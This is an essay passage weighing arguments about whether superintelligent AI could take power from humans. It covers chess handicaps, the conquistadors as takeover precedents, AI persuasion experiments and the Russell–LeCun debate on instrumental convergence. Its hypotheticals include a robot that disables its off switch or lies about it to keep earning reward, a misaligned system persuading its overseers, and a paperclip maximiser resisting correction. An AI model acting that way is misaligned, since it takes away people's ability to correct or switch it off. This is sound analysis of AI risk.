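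Chollet's essay contained a stronger objection, that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when the results are averaged over every possible problem. The theorem is correct, but "every possible problem" includes universes in which the past gives no clue to the future. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a rule for predicting coin flips, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is

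(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule soon predicts well for any coin with a fixed bias, while a method that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 predicts well only if the bias is 0.73. A person is more general still. Someone who sees heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails will spot the pattern, but Laplace's rule will only give heads a probability of about one-third. None of these methods is best in every conceivable universe, but some can handle far more of the situations that arise in the actual one.

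Intelligence could still have a ceiling. In a later post, which Towell quotes and criticizes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet describes intelligence as the efficiency of a conversion, with an upper limit. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further work hardly matters. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't like height but considers the post mostly wrong. Even if people were close to Chollet's limit, a machine could still run faster, remember more and exist in many copies. These advantages would give it more power, whether or not anyone counted them as intelligence.

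### What thinking cannot replace

Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds up progress. He argues that nobody can find out how cells age by reading all the papers and thinking about them. Someone has to run experiments, many of which will give contradictory results and require further experiments. Ngo conceded much the same about his 10,000 fast-thinking scientists.

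Yudkowsky accepts that such limits exist. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster but who could do no new experiments in physics or biology. He thought that progress in AI might then speed up by a factor of only 50. A standard formula for speeding up part of a job shows what he and Kelly disagree about. If a proportion p of the work is thinking, and thinking becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

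1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With s at 1,000, Yudkowsky's factor of 50 requires p to be about 0.98, so that only 2 percent of the original time goes on anything except thought. If half the time goes on waiting for experiments, the factor is just under 2, and making the thinkers a million times faster would change almost nothing.

In the formula, p is fixed, but clever people try to change it. Yudkowsky expected the fast researchers to choose smaller experiments that finished sooner. More generally, he wrote, smart agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them. He said this is why the world economy is still growing and did not run out of wheat in the Middle Ages.

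Protein folding provides evidence for both sides. In 2017 Yudkowsky named it as a problem that a superhuman mind might solve, and within a few years DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most proteins with great accuracy. Its predictions replaced many experiments, but only because it had learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out in the laboratory over half a century.

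### Skill against resources at chess

Chess offers a cleaner way to compare skill with resources, because players can measure both. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. A lead of 800 gives about 0.99, and the leading chess engines have ratings roughly that far above the best human's. (The comparison is approximate, because engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines.) In an even game, then, the extra skill is practically decisive.

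Games in which the engine starts without a piece show how much that piece is worth against this skill. In April 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against Komodo, then one of the strongest engines, which began each game without a knight. Smerdon won 5–1. That score corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(5), or about 280 Elo points. If Komodo would have been some 900 points stronger from a normal starting position, the knight was worth nearly 1,200 points. The extra knight turned near-certain defeat into a comfortable victory, though six games are too few to give a precise figure for its value.

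A stronger player with smaller handicaps still lost. In 2016 Komodo gave Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, a different advantage in each of four games, such as an extra pawn or several free moves, and won the match 2½–1½.

Engines have since become better at playing with fewer pieces than their opponents. The volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero built versions for such games, which set traps and avoid exchanges that would simplify the position. Leela has beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. Even without its queen, the most valuable piece, it regularly beats capable amateurs in fast games, although a grandmaster with a queen's advantage and time to think should beat it easily.

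Skill can therefore make up for a shortage of resources, though how much depends on the opponent and the time available. In chess, a player who starts a piece down can win it back if the opponent is prone to mistakes. But some resources are still necessary. A player with only a king cannot checkmate anyone, no matter how deeply he calculates, and an AI with no access to money, machines or people would be in the same position.

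Chess leaves out most of what the critics and defenders disagree about. Both players see the whole board and know all the rules. Neither can build new pieces or persuade opposing pieces to change sides, which favours the side with more resources, since in life a clever agent that starts with few can acquire more. Nobody outside can stop the game when the engine is winning, which favours the engine.

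Greater numbers can also be less of an advantage than they appear. Yudkowsky mentions the chess game that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, won against thousands of people who coordinated over the internet, led by four chess masters. A thousand brains that communicate through slow human speech do not add up to one brain a thousand times as powerful. But the crowd had only one move to make at a time, whereas the people in an army or an economy can work on thousands of tasks at once.

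### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru seem to show a handful of people with a moderate advantage defeating whole empires. The conquistadors' weapons were better than their opponents' but nothing like a modern army's. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, concluded from these conquests in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that a takeover might not require an overwhelming lead in technology.

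Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, but they did not defeat the Aztec empire alone. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove them out of the capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of them. Smallpox then spread through the city and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, and a large part of the population. The army that besieged and took Tenochtitlan in 1521 was mostly indigenous. Tens of thousands of allies fought alongside Cortés, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs.

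Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men, 168 of them, when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca in November 1532. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother. The war followed the death of their father, possibly from a European disease that had spread ahead of the Europeans. Peoples whom the Incas had conquered joined the Spanish. Even so, an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

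Disease weakens the comparison with AI, because it killed enormous numbers of people without anyone planning it. The allies are harder to assess. Critics count allies among the things an agent needs besides intelligence, and they can say the victory was largely the allies' own, since the allies supplied most of the force. But Cortés began without them and, in a country whose languages he didn't speak, won them over within months because the society was already divided. Many Tlaxcalans probably thought they were using the Spaniards.

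There is also a selection problem, because people remember the expeditions that worked. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528 with much the same equipment, and only four of them are known to have survived.

There is no reason to think that the Spaniards who conquered the Aztecs and the Incas were more intelligent than the people they defeated. The Spaniards had steel, horses, ships, immunity to certain diseases and experience of similar conquests in the Caribbean. Their success shows that a small group can gain control of a large society through a combination of modest advantages and luck. It doesn't show that greater intelligence is one of those advantages, so a critic of the gorilla analogy can cite the conquests as examples of power that came from other sources.

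### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this distinction part of a general view of AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think that discussions of intelligence conflate capability and power. Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, and power is the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans can change the planet's climate, although their bodies and brains differ little from those of people who lived before agriculture. In that sense, Narayanan and Kapoor write, knowledge and tools have already made modern people "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors.

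In the usual story of an AI takeover, AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and this power leads to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing, but they would concentrate on keeping capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They say that people who worry about superintelligence think this is hopeless, and so try to give powerful systems the right goals instead.

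A defender of the gorilla analogy can accept the distinction and reply that if humans gained power by inventing technology, a machine that is better at inventing technology could gain power the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will have the machine. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help, because humans can absorb other intelligences into their own.

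This answer may fail in cases like chess. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a human teamed with a chess engine can hardly do better than defer to it. The person still moves the pieces and could refuse to, but all the judgement comes from the machine. A finance minister who depended on an economic model in the same way would keep the legal authority but lose any independent basis for using it. Narayanan and Kapoor think such cases will be rare. They argue that machines beat people by a wide margin at chess because it rewards speed, and that few important tasks do. They also argue that many other tasks involve too much randomness for any person or machine to do much better than trained people already can.

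They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a long delay between AI's capabilities and their effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain between the two, since both benefits and risks arise when people put AI to use. Electric dynamos were in use for nearly 40 years before factories gained much from them, because owners first had to rebuild the factories around production lines. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. A tool that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection,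 looked accurate when its makers tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

### Persuasion and software

Evidence relevant to the prediction about persuasion soon appeared in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a human or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

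The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. Some had won a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 43 of them came back for about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them |
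|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

These results give some support to the reply that humans differ very little from one another compared with the differences in question, though on a smaller scale than Yudkowsky has in mind. The coached debaters were 5 points better than ordinary people, and the AI was 4.1 points better than the coached debaters. The AI was therefore above the human range by nearly the width of that range, which is far less than the gap between people and chimpanzees.

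Speed explained the AI's lead. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, the persuasive effect closely tracked the number of claims, more so than the number of accurate claims. People mostly could not tell which claims were false.

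Per word, the AI was no more persuasive than a well-prepared debater, which fits the view that humans are near the limit of persuasive skill. But Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued that speed makes little difference in most areas, and here speed accounted for the AI's whole lead over the coached debaters. A political campaign using such a system has no reason to slow it down.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some talked to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had collected more than £800,000 for the charity, and others talked to the AI. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Strictly speaking, the experiment does not test the prediction about self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to similar experiments because people often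 give to charity without being persuaded. Losing a pound is also very different from handing over a password or control of a country.

The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Lasting influence would require repeated contact, which depends on access to platforms and on people's willingness to keep talking, and few people spend 14 minutes arguing about politics with a stranger unless they are paid.

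Even where AI persuasion brings real influence, that influence may belong to people rather than to the machine. Hackenburg and colleagues think it could go to organizations that already have the most resources, or to the companies that supply the best systems and decide which positions those systems will argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. In all these cases, people hold the power that the software's abilities create, as the critics say they will. But Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that a misaligned system could use persuasion on the people whose job is to check it, in which case the system itself would hold power.

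Software development shows a different gap between capability and effect. In a study published in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had increased coding activity far more than it had increased releases of finished software. This is unsurprising, because speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole job by less. Suppose writing code is 40 percent of the work on a new program, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. If AI makes the coding three times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.4 times as fast, and even instantaneous coding would make it only about 1.7 times as fast.

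Chollet makes a similar point about whole jobs. In a remark that Thompson quotes, he says that AI still cannot work without supervision and that no job from 2022 can be done entirely by AI, not even translation or customer support. His claim could be true even if AI did most of the tasks in such a job, as long as a person was still needed for some of them.

A critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. A dynamo could not help redesign the factory around it, whereas AI systems can do some of the testing, reviewing and planning that now slow software development. A company that wants the full benefit of faster coding has a reason to give them that work. It would release more software, but its staff would also give up some of their chances to say no.

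## The objection that intelligence brings no will to dominate

Chollet, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that great intelligence would give a machine power over people. Other critics ask why a machine that could take power would want to. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this objection in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They think the fear of an AI takeover comes from confusing intelligence with the drive to dominate.

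LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. It helps an agent reach a goal but does not supply one, just as horns help an animal win a fight without making it want one. Animals have goals because natural selection gave them instincts to survive and reproduce. Humans descend from primates that were often violent and whose intelligence helped them gain rank and have offspring, so people are used to seeing intelligence and the pursuit of rank together. AI systems have no such ancestors and never needed a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them, and nothing makes them seek dominance.

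LeCun and Zador still expect AI to lead to new weapons, lost jobs and perhaps greater inequality. They deny only that machines are likely to take over by accident.

Machines could seek dominance even though they have no evolutionary ancestors. Hendrycks thinks competition between companies already selects AI systems for their ability to spread and gain influence. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, including many accounts of ambition and revenge, so they might acquire human attitudes to rank without having evolved. Neither point shows that machines will seek dominance.

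### Eagles, aeroplanes and clever staff

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had already made much the same argument in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He wrote that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He found it telling that many prophets of technology never imagine AI developing "along female lines", fully able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

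Pinker answers the comparison with animals in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Jet planes fly better than eagles, he writes, yet nobody worries that a jet will swoop down and seize cattle. Eagles hunt because natural selection gave them hunger as well as wings, and aircraft designers had no reason to copy the hunger. He argues that an AI designed by people could likewise be as obliging as the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat.

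Some of Pinker's other reassurances are less convincing now. In 2015 he called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow", and in the later piece he said he knew of no projects to build an AGI. Several companies now say they are trying to build one. But his distinction between intelligence and motivation doesn't depend on how fast the technology develops.

LeCun restated the objection in a 2023 social media post, which The Decoder reported in *'Apex species': Humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*. He had no doubt that AI systems would one day be more intelligent than people in every domain, but he wrote that humans would remain the "apex species", meaning the one that sets the overall agenda. He compared future AI systems to staff who are often cleverer than the politicians and business leaders they work for but mostly don't want their boss's job. He said people would design AI to be like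 such staff, and that it would not compete with people for the same resources or have survival as its primary goal.

The comparison with staff illustrates intelligence without ambition well, but staff can thwart their boss without wanting to replace her. An official who supports a new railway may withhold an unfavourable cost estimate from the minister because he expects her to cancel the project if she sees it. He doesn't want to be minister, but his aim for the railway has prevailed over hers.

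### Rank among elephants and orangutans

LeCun and Zador suggest that if humans had evolved from elephants or orangutans, they would be less likely to see an inevitable link between intelligence and dominance. Female Asian elephants, they write, live in tightly cooperative groups without clear hierarchies or matriarchs. Orangutans live largely alone, and although males occasionally fight over females, the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

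Research on elephants supports part of this objection. *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants* (De Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer, 2016) compared elephants in a Sri Lankan national park with African savannah elephants in Kenya. In six years in Sri Lanka, observers recorded only 75 interactions in which one female asserted herself over another or gave way to her. Observers in Kenya had recorded 264 in fewer hours.

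In a strict hierarchy, if Anna outranks Bella and Bella outranks Clara, then Anna outranks Clara. The African elephants in Kenya showed this pattern more often than chance would produce, but the Asian elephants in Sri Lanka did not. Older Asian females still tended to win, though younger ones beat their elders in 19 percent of interactions, compared with 8 percent among the African elephants. The researchers found no clear matriarchs in Sri Lanka.

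These findings do not fit the description of tightly cooperative groups. The Sri Lankan females kept splitting into small parties whose membership changed, and observers often saw them alone. De Silva and colleagues think this is one reason the hierarchy was so weak, because a female who can easily walk away from a rival does not need to submit to her.

Observers may also have missed signs of rank. Chelliah, an elephant researcher quoted in Mongabay's *Asian elephant herds lack clear matriarchs, strict hierarchies* (2016), pointed out that elephants may settle their rank through chemical signals, slight changes of posture or sounds too low for people to hear. De Silva and colleagues consider a strong hidden hierarchy unlikely, because females from different social units rarely met.

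LeCun and Zador do not mention the African elephants, though these help their case in one way. If two closely related and highly intelligent animals differ so much in their attention to rank, intelligence alone can't explain the difference. But testosterone is not an obvious explanation either, since all the animals compared were female. De Silva and colleagues point to the environment. The Kenyan site gets about 350 millimetres of rain a year and the Sri Lankan site about 1,510, so food and water are scarcer in Kenya. The Kenyan elephants also face a greater threat from predators, which makes leaving the group riskier.

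The orangutan example is weaker because male orangutans do compete for dominance. In 2019 LeCun spoke of a "lack of domination behavior" in orangutans, and in his 2023 post he said that they have no drive to dominate because they are not a social species. But some males grow large cheek pads, called flanges, and can be twice the size of males without them. In *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population* (2024), Scott, Banes and colleagues studied encounters in Borneo in which a second male approached a male and female who were together. The newcomer displaced an unflanged male in 60 percent of encounters but a flanged male in only 10 percent, and no unflanged male displaced a flanged one.

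Flanged males avoid one another or fight. Scott and colleagues observed only six interactions between them in seven years, too few to work out a ranking, although all six were consistent with one. The males' wounds suggest that they fight more than observers see. *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk* reports that other orangutans had wounded 81 percent of the males that researchers at the same site had followed for at least five days. A solitary life makes contests rare but does not seem to remove the drive to compete.

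Testosterone partly explains dominance in some animals. *Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)* reports that a surge of androgens, the hormones that include testosterone, triggers musth, a period when males compete for females. But *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* (2025) found that females win an average of 82 percent of their contests with males in solitary primate species, compared with 18 percent in species that live in groups. Female dominance was more common where females competed more with one another.

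Other writers have drawn the opposite lesson from orangutans. *No More Sneaking Around* (2026) describes how the book *Demonic Males* used orangutans' forced copulations to support the claim that men inherited a tendency to violence and dominance from an ancestor shared with the other great apes. Barnett's complaint about choosing between a chimpanzee and a golden retriever applies here too.

LeCun and Zador's objection requires only that an animal can be very intelligent and care little about rank, and the Sri Lankan elephants support this. But the same research suggests that struggles over rank arise largely from competition for food, water and mates. Conflict between machines and people may therefore depend less on the machines' instincts than on whether they would need the same things as people.

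### Harm without a wish to dominate

Humans have harmed gorillas mostly in the way a farmer does when clearing forest to grow a crop, without any will to dominate them. The analogy therefore requires only that machines have aims that conflict with people's and enough power to prevail.

Suppose a road through the forest is worth V to the people who might build it and does an amount of harm H to the gorillas. The builders multiply the gorillas' harm by a weight w, which shows how much they care about it compared with their own gains. They build the road if

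V > wH.

People can harm gorillas without hating them. If they hated gorillas, w would be negative, because they would count the harm as a benefit. If w is zero, they build every road that is worth anything to them. Even if they care a little and w is 0.1, they will build a road worth 10 that does 50 units of harm, because they count the harm as only 5.

This also weakens LeCun's assurance that AI would not compete with people for the same resources. A miner wants the ore under a hillside and a gorilla wants the plants growing on it, but the miner can't get the ore without digging up the plants.

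LeCun could reply that the miner's wants also come from evolution. The miner digs because he needs to eat, has children to support and would like a better house. A machine with no appetites might have no use for the hillside, and so never come into conflict with the gorilla or anybody else. The history of gorillas shows that conflict doesn't require a will to dominate, but it doesn't explain why a machine would want anything that people need.

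### Goals that serve other goals

Defenders of the argument answer this objection by pointing to instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to other goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, contrasts these with final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. He credits Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) with the idea that some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, improving oneself and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. This idea is usually called the instrumental convergence thesis. For example, more computers would help both a system trying to prove theorems and one trying to sell shoes.

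Bostrom combined the instrumental convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which states that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. The orthogonality thesis is very close to Pinker's view that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence". Pinker concludes that nobody should expect an intelligent machine to be domineering. Bostrom sees no reason to expect kindness either, and argues that a machine with neither trait might still seek resources and resist being switched off.

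Pinker also discusses machines that pursue a badly chosen goal, such as an AI that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level. He calls such scenarios self-refuting. He argues that an AI clever enough to rewire human brains would be unlikely to make elementary mistakes about what its instructions meant, because interpreting people's intentions is part of intelligence.

This argument is hard to reconcile with Pinker's separation of intelligence from motivation. A con artist understands what his victim wants and doesn't care. Similarly, a machine could understand that the engineers would hate to see the town flooded and still be indifferent. Pinker could answer that engineers would give the machine the goal of doing what people intend. That may be true, but it is a claim about what engineers will manage to build, and it doesn't follow from the nature of intelligence.

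In a later debate with Scott Aaronson, Pinker wrote of people imagining that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". A reader commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained that Pinker still showed no familiarity with instrumental convergence after years of such debates. LeCun and Zador had to answer the instrumental convergence argument soon after their article appeared.

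### A robot that fetches coffee

LeCun posted the article on Facebook in 2019, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun and Hinton. A member of LessWrong, an online forum whose members often discuss AI risk, copied the exchange there as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

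Russell described a simple robot as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses a series of actions and receives rewards that depend on the results. The robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell called it "a simple mathematical observation" that the best policy for getting coffee includes pressing the button. The robot needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to do so.

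Suppose the coffee is worth a reward R, the chance that somebody switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee is p, and it costs the robot c to prevent this. If the robot does nothing about the switch, its expected reward is (1 − p)R. If it makes sure that nobody can switch it off, it gets R − c. A robot that cares only about reward will therefore interfere when

R − c > (1 − p)R, which simplifies to c < pR.

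With R = 100 and p = 0.01, pR is 1, so the robot will interfere at any cost below 1. If interfering costs nothing, as in Russell's example, the robot will interfere even when its chance of being switched off is one in a million.

Zador asked why attacking the person would be the best solution. An ordinary robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots that people had built to protect themselves. An all-powerful robot could secure its off switch in endless other ways, such as surrounding it with a force field. He compared Russell's solution to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is correct but neither natural nor likely.

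The calculation can also include the chance of retaliation. If people would destroy the robot with probability q for interfering, before it could deliver the coffee, interference is worthwhile only when c < (p − q)R. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.05, the right-hand side is −4, so the robot leaves the switch alone even if c is zero. But q depends on how well people can detect and punish the robot. If a more capable robot faced a q of only 0.001, it would again interfere for any c below 0.9.

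Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem. In Russell's original version, pressing the button was the best choice. He added that he wants to avoid a robot that prevents anyone from ever switching it off, even if it hurts nobody. So Zador's force field would save the person's life but still leave people without control of the robot.

In an interview that LeCun quoted, Russell claimed that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself. This is too strong, since a machine whose goal is to be switched off by noon has no reason to keep running after noon. The coffee robot would also have little reason to avoid being switched off if its only goal was for the coffee to arrive and a second robot would bring it anyway. The argument applies to goals that depend on the machine's continued operation, including most of the work people would want from a capable AI system.

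### LeCun's safeguards

LeCun said that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them terrible objectives with no safeguards. He listed five reasons not to worry:

1. The robot has no further reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, so people can turn it off then.
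2. Designers would include safeguards in the objective.
3. They would also include a way to add new terms when the machine behaved badly in some unforeseen way.
4. Physics limits even a superintelligent machine, which would be vulnerable to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one.
5. A second machine, designed only to neutralize the first, would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones.

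The second item directly changes the calculation. If the designers subtract a penalty L whenever the robot tampers with its switch or harms someone, the robot will interfere only when c + L < pR. A penalty larger than pR removes any incentive to interfere. With the earlier numbers, a penalty of 2 is enough. Since p can't be more than 1, any penalty above 100 is enough for a single cup, however likely the person is to reach for the switch. LeCun compared a machine without such terms to a car without brakes and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one.

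However, the penalty has to cover every way of defeating the switch. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for touching the switch or hurting a person, but the robot loses 0.5 if it tells its owner that the switch is broken. Since 0.5 is less than 1, the robot lies. The designers can penalize lying, but then the robot might wait until the owner is in the shower. Richard Mallah, who joined the exchange on Russell's side, said that there were too many such caveats to add each one explicitly. He also thought that people would rush to make money from AI before it was safe enough.

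The size of the penalty also has to match the task. If a robot expects to serve ten cups a day for ten years, that is 36,500 cups, or 3.65 million units of reward. A 1 percent chance of losing all of it is an expected loss of 36,500 units, far more than a penalty of 1,000. LeCun's first safeguard doesn't help, because this robot's job is never finished. He had warned against open-ended objectives, but running a power grid or a company is an open-ended job.

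LeCun could raise the penalty for tampering with the switch to a million, which would deter the robot from doing so, but an equally large penalty for any harm to people could make the robot useless. If each trip across the kitchen carried a 1-in-5,000 chance of scalding somebody, the expected penalty would be 200, twice the value of the coffee, so the robot would never make the trip. Designers have to balance safety against usefulness even for a coffee robot, though engineers often manage such trade-offs in other machines.

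LeCun's third safeguard is his best answer to the loopholes, because it lets designers correct the objective when a loophole appears, so they don't have to foresee them all. He added that part of a machine's objective should be trainable, so that its handlers could teach it to behave without reprogramming it. He thought this would be much easier than making people behave, since education and laws can only influence human motives from outside.

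LeCun also argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, and he again gave orangutans as evidence, but their wounds make them a poor example. In the coffee calculation, the strength of the instrumental goal is pR, the amount the robot expects to lose. This is small when the robot has little to lose, but for a system with a large, long-running task it could outweigh many of the penalties in the objective.

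Russell joked that the American gun lobby would approve of Zador's protector robots. Bengio took this to mean that defensive robots would also carry weapons and could have the wrong objectives. LeCun answered that he had in mind something like police with authority only over AI systems, not an army. But his claim that specialized machines beat general ones is easier to accept for chess than for policing, because a machine that polices another must handle any kind of harm the other attempts, from fraud to cutting off power.

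### Russell's uncertain robot

Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the exchange, asked why people would build machines that did not share their values. Russell answered that people do this all the time. Designers normally assume they know the objective and give it to the machine as fixed. Social media companies, for example, had built systems to maximize clicks.

LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his point, because Facebook's system was not especially intelligent but reached billions of people, and the company had given it the wrong objective. LeCun considered the episode unremarkable because people had noticed bad effects and corrected them. The episode fits both interpretations, since it shows that competent people can give a powerful system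 a bad objective and that they can replace the objective if the system doesn't resist.

Russell would rather designers build a machine that is uncertain about what people want, and so lets them switch it off, than keep looking for the right penalty. In lecture slides from 2020, he adds that the machine should learn people's preferences from what they do.

To see why such a machine would leave its switch alone, suppose the coffee robot is about to use the last of the beans. It thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its owner would be pleased, which has a value of 100, and a 10 percent chance that she is saving them for guests, in which case using them has a value of −500. If it disables its switch and makes the coffee, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or 40. If it leaves the switch alone, and she stops it only when she wants to keep the beans, the expected value is 0.9 × 100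 + 0.1 × 0, or 90. The robot gains 50 by leaving her in control because it learns from her use of the switch whether she is saving the beans.

The gain disappears if the robot becomes certain that she wants the coffee. It also shrinks if she often presses the switch by mistake. Russell's proposal therefore depends on the robot remaining appropriately uncertain and on people being fairly good judges of their own interests. Like LeCun's trainable objective, it has the machine learn from people what it should do. Bengio, who agreed with LeCun that film-style takeovers were the wrong picture, said he liked Russell's approach.

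### What remains in dispute

Near the end of the exchange, LeCun listed points on which he thought he and Russell might agree. Nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives, and must do so whenever bad effects appear. People should also be able to adjust objectives easily through ordinary interaction, much as parents teach children. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing a machine that had a bad objective, was powerful enough to threaten humanity, and was "(somehow) un-modifiable".

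Instrumental goals suggest how that could happen. Häggström imagines a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which considers protecting ecosystems instead. It can judge the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, so it would usually keep the goal it has. For the same reason, it would resist engineers who tried to correct it. Häggström allows for exceptions. The machine would change its goal if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip in sight unless it switched to protecting ecosystems, and promised it 10¹⁷ paperclips for agreeing, because switching would then lead to more paperclips.

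If Häggström is right, the designers have to make the machine willing to accept corrections before it can refuse them. LeCun expects them to do so, because they will control its firmware and will have spent years correcting weaker systems. Bengio was less sure that they would have enough time. He said that a badly chosen objective did limited and local damage when agents were weak. More powerful agents can exploit mistakes in the objective more easily, and each mistake does more harm, so people have less warning.

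Bengio suspected that the two sides also differed in how much risk they would accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of solving the problem, whereas Russell would not be, because human existence was at stake. If the 99.9 percent were instead the chance that any one powerful system was safe, and people built 1,000 such systems whose failures were independent, the chance that all of them were safe would be 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. Bengio also worried that someone might release a dangerous system out of greed or stupidity even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one.

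LeCun also objected that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said that developers trained a system in advance to optimize an objective, and that it then carried out its task without regard to that objective. The first part of his remark no longer holds, because developers now sell AI agents that plan and act over many steps. The second part still matters for the coffee example, because the robot in it calculates which action will bring the most reward, whereas a trained system may simply repeat the sort of behaviour that earned reward in training. If nothing in training rewarded the system for protecting its off switch, it might never try to do so.

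AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, complains that neither side asked the right question. Russell had shown that seeking power is the best strategy in one small example, and Zador had answered that such cases are rare. Turner thinks they should have debated how likely seeking power is to be the best strategy in the real world, given the objectives an AI might plausibly have. For anyone worried mainly about trained systems, he adds, the question is how likely a system is to learn to seek power.

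## The view that people can govern machines smarter than themselves

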